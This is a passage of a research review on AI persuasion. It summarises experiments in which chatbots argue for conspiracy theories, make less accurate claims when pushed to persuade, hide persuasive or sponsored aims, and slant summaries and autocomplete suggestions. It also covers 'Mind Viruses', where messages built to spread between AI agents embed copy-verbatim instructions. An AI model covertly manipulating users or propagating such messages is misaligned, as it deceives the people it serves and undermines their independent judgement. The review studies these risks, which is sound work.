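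These are only correlations, and the causation may run the other way. A chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative when the user already agrees, and to keep rebutting a user who still disagrees. The five-point rating also measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims a reply made, and a reply can make a dozen checkable claims without naming a source. Still, the drop for GPT-5 came from random assignment, so it is good evidence that asking a model for more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive.

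### What training and instructions change

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows more about where claim density comes from. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and gave each model one of eight persuasive strategies. A plain instruction to "be as persuasive as you can" produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to use facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two methods that work well for human campaigners, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their experiences), did worse than the plain instruction.

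Giving the model information about the user added only about 0.4 points. Making models bigger helped somewhat more, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation.

Further training could increase persuasion more than either. The researchers built a reward model similar to those used in preference training, but it predicted how far a reply would change the user's opinion instead of how highly people would rate it. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of two freely downloadable models from about 7.3 to 9.6 points. The smaller of the two became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

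More persuasive versions usually made more claims and were less accurate. Across all conditions, another model rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The table shows the effects of some other changes.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
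|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Telling an open model to invent its information | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −2.5 points |

One explanation is that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Another is that a model pressed for more facts runs out of good ones and starts adding doubtful ones. The last row supports the second explanation, since allowing the model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. But this is weak evidence, because that instruction hardly changed how often the model was wrong. A further analysis also supports the second explanation, finding that more inaccurate claims weren't associated with more persuasion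 when the total number of claims was held constant.

Of the changes in the table, OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o is the closest to unintended harm. The newer version argued more persuasively but less accurately than the older one, and no other change reduced accuracy as much. Both versions had instructions to persuade in these experiments, but OpenAI was presumably not training its model to argue about British politics.

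Newer models may make more claims without any change in their instructions. In their experiment on disclosure, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a newer model the persuasive instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. The newer model made 2.0 checkable claims per message, 2.9 times the earlier 0.7. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the change of model is the most obvious reason for the increase, but this wasn't a controlled comparison. Persuasion didn't triple along with the claims, since people who saw no label moved by 12.6 points.

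### Confident words

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation. In the experiment, people answered ten two-option quiz questions, on subjects such as trivia and forecasts of future events, while a persuader argued for the right or wrong answer, assigned at random for each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for success. Quiz takers knew that the persuader might be a human or an AI, and that its advice might not help.

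They chose the option Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, and the option a human argued for 59.9% of the time.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Quiz score after truthful persuasion (70.2% alone) | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Quiz score after deceptive persuasion (70.2% alone) | 55.1% | 62.4% |

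Claude helped people more than human persuaders did when it argued for correct answers, and hurt them more when it argued for wrong ones. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was reliably more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

To explain Claude's lead, Liu and colleagues looked at the persuaders' words. Claude used more "maximizers", words like "absolutely" and "completely" that express total certainty, and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. In an analysis of five text features, only maximizers reliably accounted for part of Claude's lead. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may persuade because they express more conviction.

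However, maximizers accounted for only about 1.4 points of a lead of about 7.9, and DeepSeek used even more of them than Claude but was less persuasive. Claude wrote 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14. The same analysis attributed 4.8 points to the number of words, but this estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or more than ten. Liu and colleagues didn't count claims, so their data don't rule out claim density as the main reason for the lead.

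In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges such as "maybe". Controlling for these differences didn't reduce its lead. Perhaps emphasis helps in a quiz, where someone has to pick one of two answers quickly, but does little in a 14-minute discussion of policy. Wu and colleagues also found that a plain, neutral tone got more people to switch sides than a very confident one. The evidence that emphatic words give models their advantage is therefore weak, although experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that stated confidence does affect belief.

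### Learning to distrust a persuader

On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, and the gap then narrowed by about one point per question. The decline was clear only on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude less often on later questions. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

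Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggest that this protection depends on being able to spot the errors. Students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions with some students, and for a wrong answer on all four with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

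When the students learned the correct answer after every question, they took the adviser's record into account. In one experiment, 67% gave up a correct answer for an adviser that had always been right before, and 21% did so for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment without feedback, where the students felt unsure about the last question, they switched 89% of the time to the answer of the adviser that had already made four errors.

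The students trusted the adviser from the beginning, and only evidence of its mistakes reduced that trust. Even those who realised that it was often wrong could not tell whether its errors were accidental or the result of instructions to mislead them.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. People working alone got 70% of the quiz questions right, so they often knew enough to notice when Claude was wrong. The students got about half of the reasoning questions right, which is no better than guessing between two options. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure museum would also struggle to notice an error and, unlike the students, gets no feedback.

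### Reasons, or a cue of strength?

The link between the number of claims and persuasion has two possible explanations. People may be responding to reasons. Someone who hears six facts about a smoking ban has more grounds for supporting it than someone who hears two, and is more likely to hear one that addresses what they care about. Alternatively, the number of claims may itself make the speaker seem credible. A listener who can't judge the individual facts may still think that anyone with so many of them must have a good case.

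An older experiment shows how to separate the effect of the number of arguments from the effect of their quality. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a new compulsory exam. When the exam would not affect the students themselves, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them, adding more strong arguments increased persuasion and adding more weak ones reduced it. People can therefore use the number of arguments as a cue on one question and weigh the arguments themselves on another.

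None of the large chatbot studies varied the number and quality of claims separately in this way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* doesn't settle which explanation is right. Its durability results are slight evidence against the cue explanation, because psychologists have found that opinions fade faster when people form them without much thought, and the AI's effects didn't fade faster than those of human persuaders. In favor of the cue explanation, the AI's long, quick replies may have given people less opportunity to find objections.

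The two interpretations overlap more than they seem to. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a policy cut hospital admissions by 12% in Scotland. If the person becomes more favourable to the policy, they are responding to a reason, and a good one if the figure is right. But they accepted the figure without checking it, because it was specific and fitted the rest of the reply, so they relied on cues to judge whether it was true. People can reason sensibly from claims they had no good grounds to accept, which would explain why accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

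### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A chatbot can use facts to correct beliefs as well as to mislead. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect was just as large two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs served emotional needs and would resist evidence. The model apparently succeeded because it could answer each person's reasons with specific facts.

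In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method works in the other direction. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief in the theory moved on a 0–100 scale.

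| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

Nearly all of the conspiracy theories were false, but the models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued against them. People even rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Costello and colleagues call the mechanism "truth-blind" from the listener's side, because people can't check claims during a conversation.

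Truth did make some difference. GPT-4o without safeguards moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. A correction straight after the conversation brought belief below its starting level. Arguing against a theory also changed what people said they would post on social media much more than arguing for one did. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused its instructions to promote the theories and often argued against them instead. People who talked to it ended up 14 points less convinced.

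The result most relevant to harm without intent came from instructing the model to be accurate. This cut the share of clearly false claims made in favour of the theories from 23% to 6% and removed about two-thirds of the effect, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. But when it argued for the theory, it still shifted people's beliefs, using true statements that suggested a false conclusion. A chatbot could do the same unintentionally, for example by listing several real oddities about an event and leaving out the ordinary explanation, and checking its statements one at a time would not reveal the problem.

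People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction the model argued, but frequent users shifted less, which complicates the fear that regular users are the most exposed. This result also points against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users might be more vulnerable, although using chatbots often isn't the same as being sophisticated about them.

### How long the effects last

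*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* contacted its participants again in September 2026. From the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people responded, typically ten months after their conversation.

| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) |

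About 14% of the AI's effect remained. Its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant. The remaining effect makes it unlikely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. In the donation experiment, no effect on giving was detectable after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues had found that between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% every month, practically nothing would be left after ten. So the loss seems to be fast at first and then to slow down, as far as different models and issues can be compared.

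The drop in belief in conspiracy theories lasted better and did not shrink over two months. Political opinions may fade faster because people keep hearing the other side from news, friends and parties, whereas hardly anyone keeps arguing for a particular theory about the moon landings. The same reasoning would apply to a wrong museum date. Nothing in daily life corrects it, so the mistaken belief may last until the person looks up the date again or forgets it.

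An effect of 1.9 points from one 14-minute conversation is small, but people who use chatbots talk to them repeatedly. Further conversations could renew the effect before it fades, or add little if people have already heard the arguments or learned to discount them. Participants in these experiments had one conversation on an issue, or at most a few, and were paid to take part. Outside an experiment, few people would choose to spend a quarter of an hour discussing rail fares with a chatbot meant to change their mind.

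## Influence from ordinary answers and writing aids

Most people use chatbots for ordinary tasks rather than debate, such as asking what happened in a strike, whether a headlamp is worth buying, or how to finish a sentence. If model text can change opinions without anyone intending it, the effect should appear in these uses, and a handful of experiments have looked for it. In some, no one intended to change participants' opinions. In others, the researchers did but hid this from participants, so the results at least show how slanted text can affect users who don't notice the slant.

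### Summaries of historical events

A latent bias is a slant in a model's ordinary answers that no user asked for. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this bias affects readers. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of protests in 1968, in which students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

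Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read default summaries from GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

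| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, deliberately liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, deliberately conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries, written without any request for a slant, had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Their effect is still small. A randomly chosen reader of a default summary would give a more liberal answer than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time.

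The result is also rather fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any group. This could be because each group was smaller than the full sample. With about 480 readers per summary, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations is barely statistically significant, and an experiment with a third as many readers would usually miss it. But their Bayesian analyses, which compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, moderately favoured no effect within the groups. The deliberately liberal summaries shifted opinions in all three groups.

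Both events were left-wing protests, so readers' opinions might have moved differently after summaries of a tax revolt, for example. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, had a liberal framing. In those cases they checked only the texts, not the effect on readers.

### Where the slant comes from

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave about 40 models the same policy questions that American voters had answered in a large survey. Every model's answers fell on the Democratic side of the scale. They also compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, which includes preference training. The models were mostly near the political centre before this training and answered much as strong Democrats do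 afterwards.

So a political slant can come largely from training whose main purpose is to make a model helpful. The comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible, since preference training is only one stage, and it can't rule out that developers wanted some of those answers.

Models probably look more partisan when they give one-word answers to survey questions than they do in ordinary use. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore took real political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three further models classified the answers to 883 of these questions. Their classifications agreed only modestly, so the figures are approximate. Most answers were classified as neutral, from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 81% for ChatGPT's original replies. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 6 to 24 percentage points.

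### Conversations with no instruction to persuade

An early study suggested that such a slant could affect voters. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 American voters talk with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Nobody had told the models to favour Biden, but about 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him. However, the study compared each person's answers before and after the conversation, and people who start near the top of a scale have little room to move except down, so the models may not have caused all of the change.

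In a stricter test, Aldahoul and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation before asking. Judging by the models' own survey answers, some leaned liberal on that topic and others leaned conservative. In the natural version, the researchers instructed the model only to stay on the topic. In the steered version, they instructed the same model to argue for one side, and participants could not see those instructions.

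The natural conversations had no detectable effect, while steering the models added 10.6 percentage points. The estimate for natural conversations was −0.2 points, a tiny movement away from the model's side, and the data are consistent with an effect of up to roughly 1.5 points in either direction. The researchers had planned to recruit up to 2,000 people but stopped at about 1,500, because by then more participants had practically no chance of changing the result.

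This seems to contradict the experiment on historical summaries. The main comparison was between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning models, so it could have missed a slant that all the models share. But neither kind differed reliably from the baseline, which combined people who talked to a deliberately balanced chatbot and people who had no conversation. After a standard conversion between the two measures, the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries falls just outside the range consistent with the data for the liberal-leaning models.

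The difference may lie in what people read. A summary of a strike has to portray the strikers in some way, and the reader takes in all of it. In a conversation about a current proposal, a model can list arguments on both sides, and the user steers it with questions. Participants probably also had firmer views on gun control than on what a 1919 strike implies about strikes today. They typed nothing in 391 of the assigned conversations, although excluding those hardly changed the result.

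### Summaries of product reviews

A model can also influence a decision by leaving something out. Researchers at the University of California San Diego asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Some read the original customer reviews and others read models' summaries of them. According to the university's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading a review. The difference is 32 percentage points, not "32% more likely" as the announcement puts it.

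The researchers had picked cases in which the model drastically changed the tone of a review, for example from negative to positive, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary summaries. An earlier version of the work, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), shows that such changes are rare. The researchers had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and used another model to label each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

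GPT-3.5's summaries were more favourable than the review in 7.9% of cases and less favourable in 8.1%. For all four models, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Only 1.4 to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. If only those reversals mattered, and each raised willingness to buy by 32 points, the average increase over all reviews would be about half a point.

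The average effect is only half a point, but an individual reader may still buy a faulty radio because the summary omitted the fault. Alessa and colleagues found one way this could happen. In 5 to 8% of cases, the summary of an Amazon review was noticeably closer in content to the beginning of the review than to its middle. If a customer praises the sound first and mentions only later that the battery died after a week, the summary may keep the praise and omit the battery problem. A reader who relies on that summary is responding reasonably, and better judgement wouldn't help, because nothing in the summary shows that a complaint is missing.

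The researchers tried 18 ways of preventing such changes, including having the model summarise the beginning, middle and end separately. Some worked for particular models and tasks, but none worked for all of them.

### Biased suggestions while people write

In the experiments on writing aids, the researchers intended the aid to influence its users, but the users had no obvious way of knowing this. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write short essays on questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggested sentence completions from a model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. When a participant typed "In my view", for example, the model might suggest that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

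Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved, and writers usually have to read a suggestion before rejecting it. The evidence about this group is weaker, however, because its members selected themselves.

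The same suggestions had less effect when people read them as a fixed text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the model's views into their own writing. This fits an old finding in psychology that people who write or speak in favour of a position often come to agree with it more. People may also be reluctant to contradict what they wrote when they answer a survey a few minutes later.

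Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on the study, now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. The experiments did not test this precaution, but it is sensible if the danger lies in letting the model supply the first idea.

Warnings made no difference, whether people saw them before or after writing. This is surprising because studies by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that warnings about a chatbot's slant or persuasive aim weakened its influence in conversations.

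One possible explanation is that a warning helps only if people can act on it. In a conversation, someone who is on guard can object, ask for a source or stop listening. A suggestion in the middle of a sentence takes a second to read, and the writer is thinking about the essay, not about whether the suggestion is biased. A general warning also doesn't identify which suggestions are slanted. The experiments don't show whether labeling each slanted suggestion would work better.

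### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments were short. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came much closer to everyday use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot. A third group had the unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

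| What people experienced | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to discuss a policy at length. Their study is the best evidence so far on how a covert slant affects people who use a chatbot for their own purposes.

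But the average effect could be small either because covert argument is weak or because people seldom raised the subject. The average is the share of people who encountered the arguments multiplied by the average effect on those people. If everyone encountered them, the average effect per person was 0.034 standard deviations. If only one user in ten did, the average effect on those users was 0.34, almost as large as that of the open conversation.

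Other experiments suggest that rarity is part of the explanation. The steered models in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues also hid their instructions, yet they shifted people's views by more than ten points in three minutes. Each conversation was entirely about the policy, so everyone who took part in one encountered the arguments. Hiding a persuasive aim evidently doesn't make a chatbot harmless when people discuss the subject with it.

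However, a model can be less persuasive when it has to hide its persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes shopping experiments in which a model promoted sponsored products. People chose a sponsored product about 61% of the time when the model could promote it freely, but only 40.7% of the time when the model was told to conceal the promotion, perhaps because it had to leave out its most persuasive arguments. Adding a "Sponsored" label and telling people beforehand that some products would be promoted lowered the 61% figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

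The size of the average matters more to society as a whole than the reason it is small, because even a strong slant does little damage if few people encounter it. But the reason matters a great deal to someone who asks a chatbot about one policy every day.

### A slant is a different cause from smooth prose

These experiments mostly concern which facts a text emphasises and how it presents them, whereas in the argument about model text, persuasion comes from credibility cues such as fluency. The two are separate because an account of a strike can be slanted or fair however well it is written.

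The comparison with Wikipedia can't isolate the effect of framing, because GPT-4o's default summaries may also have differed in clarity, length and tone. In an earlier experiment, Karell and colleagues found that people remembered more from ChatGPT's summaries of such events than from Wikipedia articles. Readers of the default summaries might therefore have become more liberal because the text was slanted, because they absorbed more of it, or both.

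The same model wrote both of the deliberately slanted summaries, presumably about equally well, and they moved readers in opposite directions relative to Wikipedia. Fluency alone can't explain that difference, though it could have made each slant more effective than it would have been in rougher prose.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of framing more directly. In the study, 336 Americans each discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots, which all ran on GPT-4 Turbo and used the same accurate facts. One chatbot was neutral, one appealed to people's values in favour of lower spending, and one appealed to them in favour of higher spending. On average, both value-framed chatbots shifted people's budget preferences in the intended direction.

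Some people moved away from the chatbot's position, including about a third of conservatives with the chatbot that favoured cuts and over half of liberals with the one that favoured increases. The size of this backlash is uncertain because the study is exploratory, covers one subject and excluded 178 of the 514 people recruited, many of whom had not finished. But the result suggests that slanted text can make readers wary when it conflicts with their values, even if it is well written.

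The null results suggest that fluent text doesn't shift political opinions unless it also argues for something and people discuss the subject. The natural and steered conversations came from the same models, which presumably wrote just as smoothly in both, but only the steered ones moved opinion. Eight weeks of fluent replies from a chatbot with a hidden slant had very little effect. Fluency may matter more for questions like the museum date, on which people have no opinion to defend.

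None of these experiments used the design needed to measure what fluency adds, which would compare four versions of each summary: fair and smooth, fair and rough, slanted and smooth, and slanted and rough. If smoothness made the slanted summary more persuasive, the smooth and rough versions would differ more in their effect on readers when the summary was slanted than when it was fair.

### Do small effects add up?

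In Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell describes the effects of the historical summaries as modest but adds that they "could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts. Aldahoul and colleagues raise the same possibility but note that the effects of single messages usually decay within days or weeks. Effects can decay between exposures and still accumulate, depending on how often people encounter the slant and how much of the earlier effect remains each time.

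Suppose each exposure moves a reader by an amount b, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect remains when the next one comes. After many exposures the total approaches

b / (1 − r)

The default summaries moved opinion by 0.10 points on the five-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of a persuasive conversation's effect remained after a month. The totals would be as follows if the same rate applied to the summaries and every summary added as much as the first.

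| Exposure | Effect remaining at the next one | Eventual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 40% | 0.17 points |
| Once a week | 81% | 0.52 points |
| Once a day | 97% | 3.3 points |

The last figure is impossible, because readers of the Wikipedia summary averaged 3.47 and the scale ends at 5. Later exposures must therefore add less than the first, at least for frequent users. This is unsurprising, since the tenth sympathetic account of a strike contains few considerations that the other nine left out. Daily use could still turn a small effect into a large one, but simply adding up the effects exaggerates the result.

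The eight-week experiment gives an idea of how much it exaggerates. If everyone had discussed the policy once a week and the effects had faded at the rate assumed above, each covert argument would have needed to add only about 0.008 standard deviations to produce the final 0.034, or about one forty-fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If people raised the subject less often, each argument would have had a larger effect, but fewer effects would have accumulated.

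Influence can build up with repeated exposure. In the face-judging experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people saw a biased system's opinion hundreds of times in one session. They changed their answer about a third of the time when it disagreed with them, and their later judgements drifted towards its bias. But few people ask a chatbot the same kind of question 300 times in a row, and a snap judgement about faces is easier to shift than a view on taxes.

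How quickly persuasion fades also varies with the subject. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects from short conversations with a chatbot built to persuade. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, so most probably didn't notice the attempt. If changes in moral values fade more slowly than changes in policy opinions, occasional exposure would be enough to keep those values shifted.

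The eight-week experiment differs from an unplanned slant in two further ways. Its chatbot argued about one policy, whereas an unplanned slant could affect answers on strikes, policing, welfare and many other subjects, so users would encounter it more often. The chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed. If the two sides were equally large, the shifts would largely cancel out in overall support. An unplanned slant pushes everyone the same way, so a shift of even one point per person would show up in a national poll.

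Factual errors accumulate differently because they have no common direction. Someone who picks up a wrong date, a wrong dose and a wrong author from a chatbot ends up with three unrelated false beliefs, none of which strengthens the others. An experiment that measures average opinion would not detect them.

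## How model text spreads through a culture

Premise 5 of the argument holds that scale and copying turn individual errors into cultural ones. A reader can pass on a wrong date or a wrong dose to others, even though the two errors don't reinforce each other in that reader's mind. Copying alone can give many people the same mistake. Mistakes evolve, with later versions spreading better than earlier ones, only if the copies also vary and some variants spread more because of how they differ.

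### Copying, variation and selection

Model text meets all three conditions (copying, variation and selection) to some extent. People copy it when they paste an answer into an email or a post. Developers copy it more loosely when they train new models on web pages that older models wrote. The text varies because a model picks its words partly at random, so two people who ask about the Marley museum get differently worded replies. Raters select among answers during preference training, and readers select again when they decide what to pass on.

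Raters and readers may select for different things. In May 2024, Google's search summaries included advice to put glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. A rater would have been unlikely to approve that answer, but people shared it widely because it was absurd, which also warned others about the summaries. The museum date is too dull for anyone to share as a joke or a warning.

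An error can become common without being catchy. Suppose each person who believes it passes it on to R others on average. If R is below 1, a chain that starts with one person reaches 1/(1 − R) people in total. If R is 0.2 and 1,000 people get the wrong year from a chatbot, 1,250 people end up believing it. A rumour with the same R would soon disappear, but the chatbot starts a new chain whenever someone asks, so the error persists. This is closer to broadcasting than to evolution, and broadcasting is enough for premise 5.

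### Are ideas copied or rebuilt?

In "An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture" (2000), Dan Sperber argued that people seldom copy ideas. Instead, they rebuild them from hints and fill in the rest from what they already know. He gave the example of laughter. One person's laugh can set off a whole room, but nobody learned to laugh from the first person, and the laughs sound alike because the people are similar. For Sperber, one thing is a copy of another only if it gets the features they share from the other.

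If people copied ideas accurately, small differences would last long enough for selection to favour the versions that spread best, as it does with genes. But if they rebuild ideas when retelling them, most of the change happens then, and ideas drift towards forms that people find easy, which Sperber called attractors. Different versions of a story can reach the same attractor even if they never compete with each other.

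Retelling can make a claim less accurate, as when people leave out the caveats of a medical trial, but it can also remove an error. Someone who has read the incorrect claim that the Marley museum dates from 1987 may tell a friend that it opened "some time in the eighties", which is true and easier to remember.

Psychologists study this drift with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game in which each participant retells the text received from the previous one. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran an early version of ChatGPT through chains that other researchers had designed for people. Like people, it tended to preserve details that were negative, threatening, socially interesting or consistent with gender stereotypes.

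In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains. They took 20 texts written by people and had each of six models pass them on 50 times. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every step, they measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

To find the attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

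final = I + s × initial

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves every text towards the same value, the attractor, which equals I/(1 − s). The closer s is to zero, the less the original text matters and the stronger the attractor. In an invented example, difficulty is measured in the years of schooling a reader needs, I is 9 and s is 0.4, so the attractor is 15 years. An easy text that starts at 5 rises to 11 after one chain and 13.4 after a second. A hard text that starts at 20 falls to 17 and then 15.8.

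Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and rude texts quickly became polite. Looser instructions also produced stronger attractors, so a model that rephrases an article will preserve more of it than one that writes something inspired by it. The first retelling sometimes predicted later ones poorly. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine retellings Llama's was much less toxic. The models are old, and Perez and colleagues did not measure whether the texts stayed true. They cite an experiment by Chuang and colleagues in which simulated groups of models showed a strong bias towards factual information, a bias that people in such groups don't share.

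In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), AI agents both copied and rebuilt ideas. The researchers set out to create messages that would persuade agents to adopt a belief and pass it on. A model rewrote a pool of candidate messages over many rounds, and the ones that spread best went into the next round. So the experiment shows what can spread between agents, but not how often such messages arise by accident.

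In one of its two set-ups, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything about the conversation except what they had written to their own files. Many messages kept spreading but gradually lost their original meaning. One started as a claim that agents depended on America's technological civilisation. Several meetings later, it had become a remark that they needed Linux and the usual kind of processor. Each agent had put the idea in its own words and made it a little more acceptable, much as Sperber's account would predict. The messages that kept their meaning often did so because they included instructions to copy them word for word.

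Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales, and the newest models were mostly harder to convert. Agents with a short warning in their instructions were almost immune to conversion.

### From chatbots into speech

If people absorb anything from chatbots without noticing, it should show in the words they use. Written text is poor evidence of this, because the writer may have pasted in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their paper covers 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation, up to April 2026.

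Researchers first had ChatGPT's models edit texts written by people and listed the words the models added. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list. They estimated how often podcasters would have used each word without ChatGPT from a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

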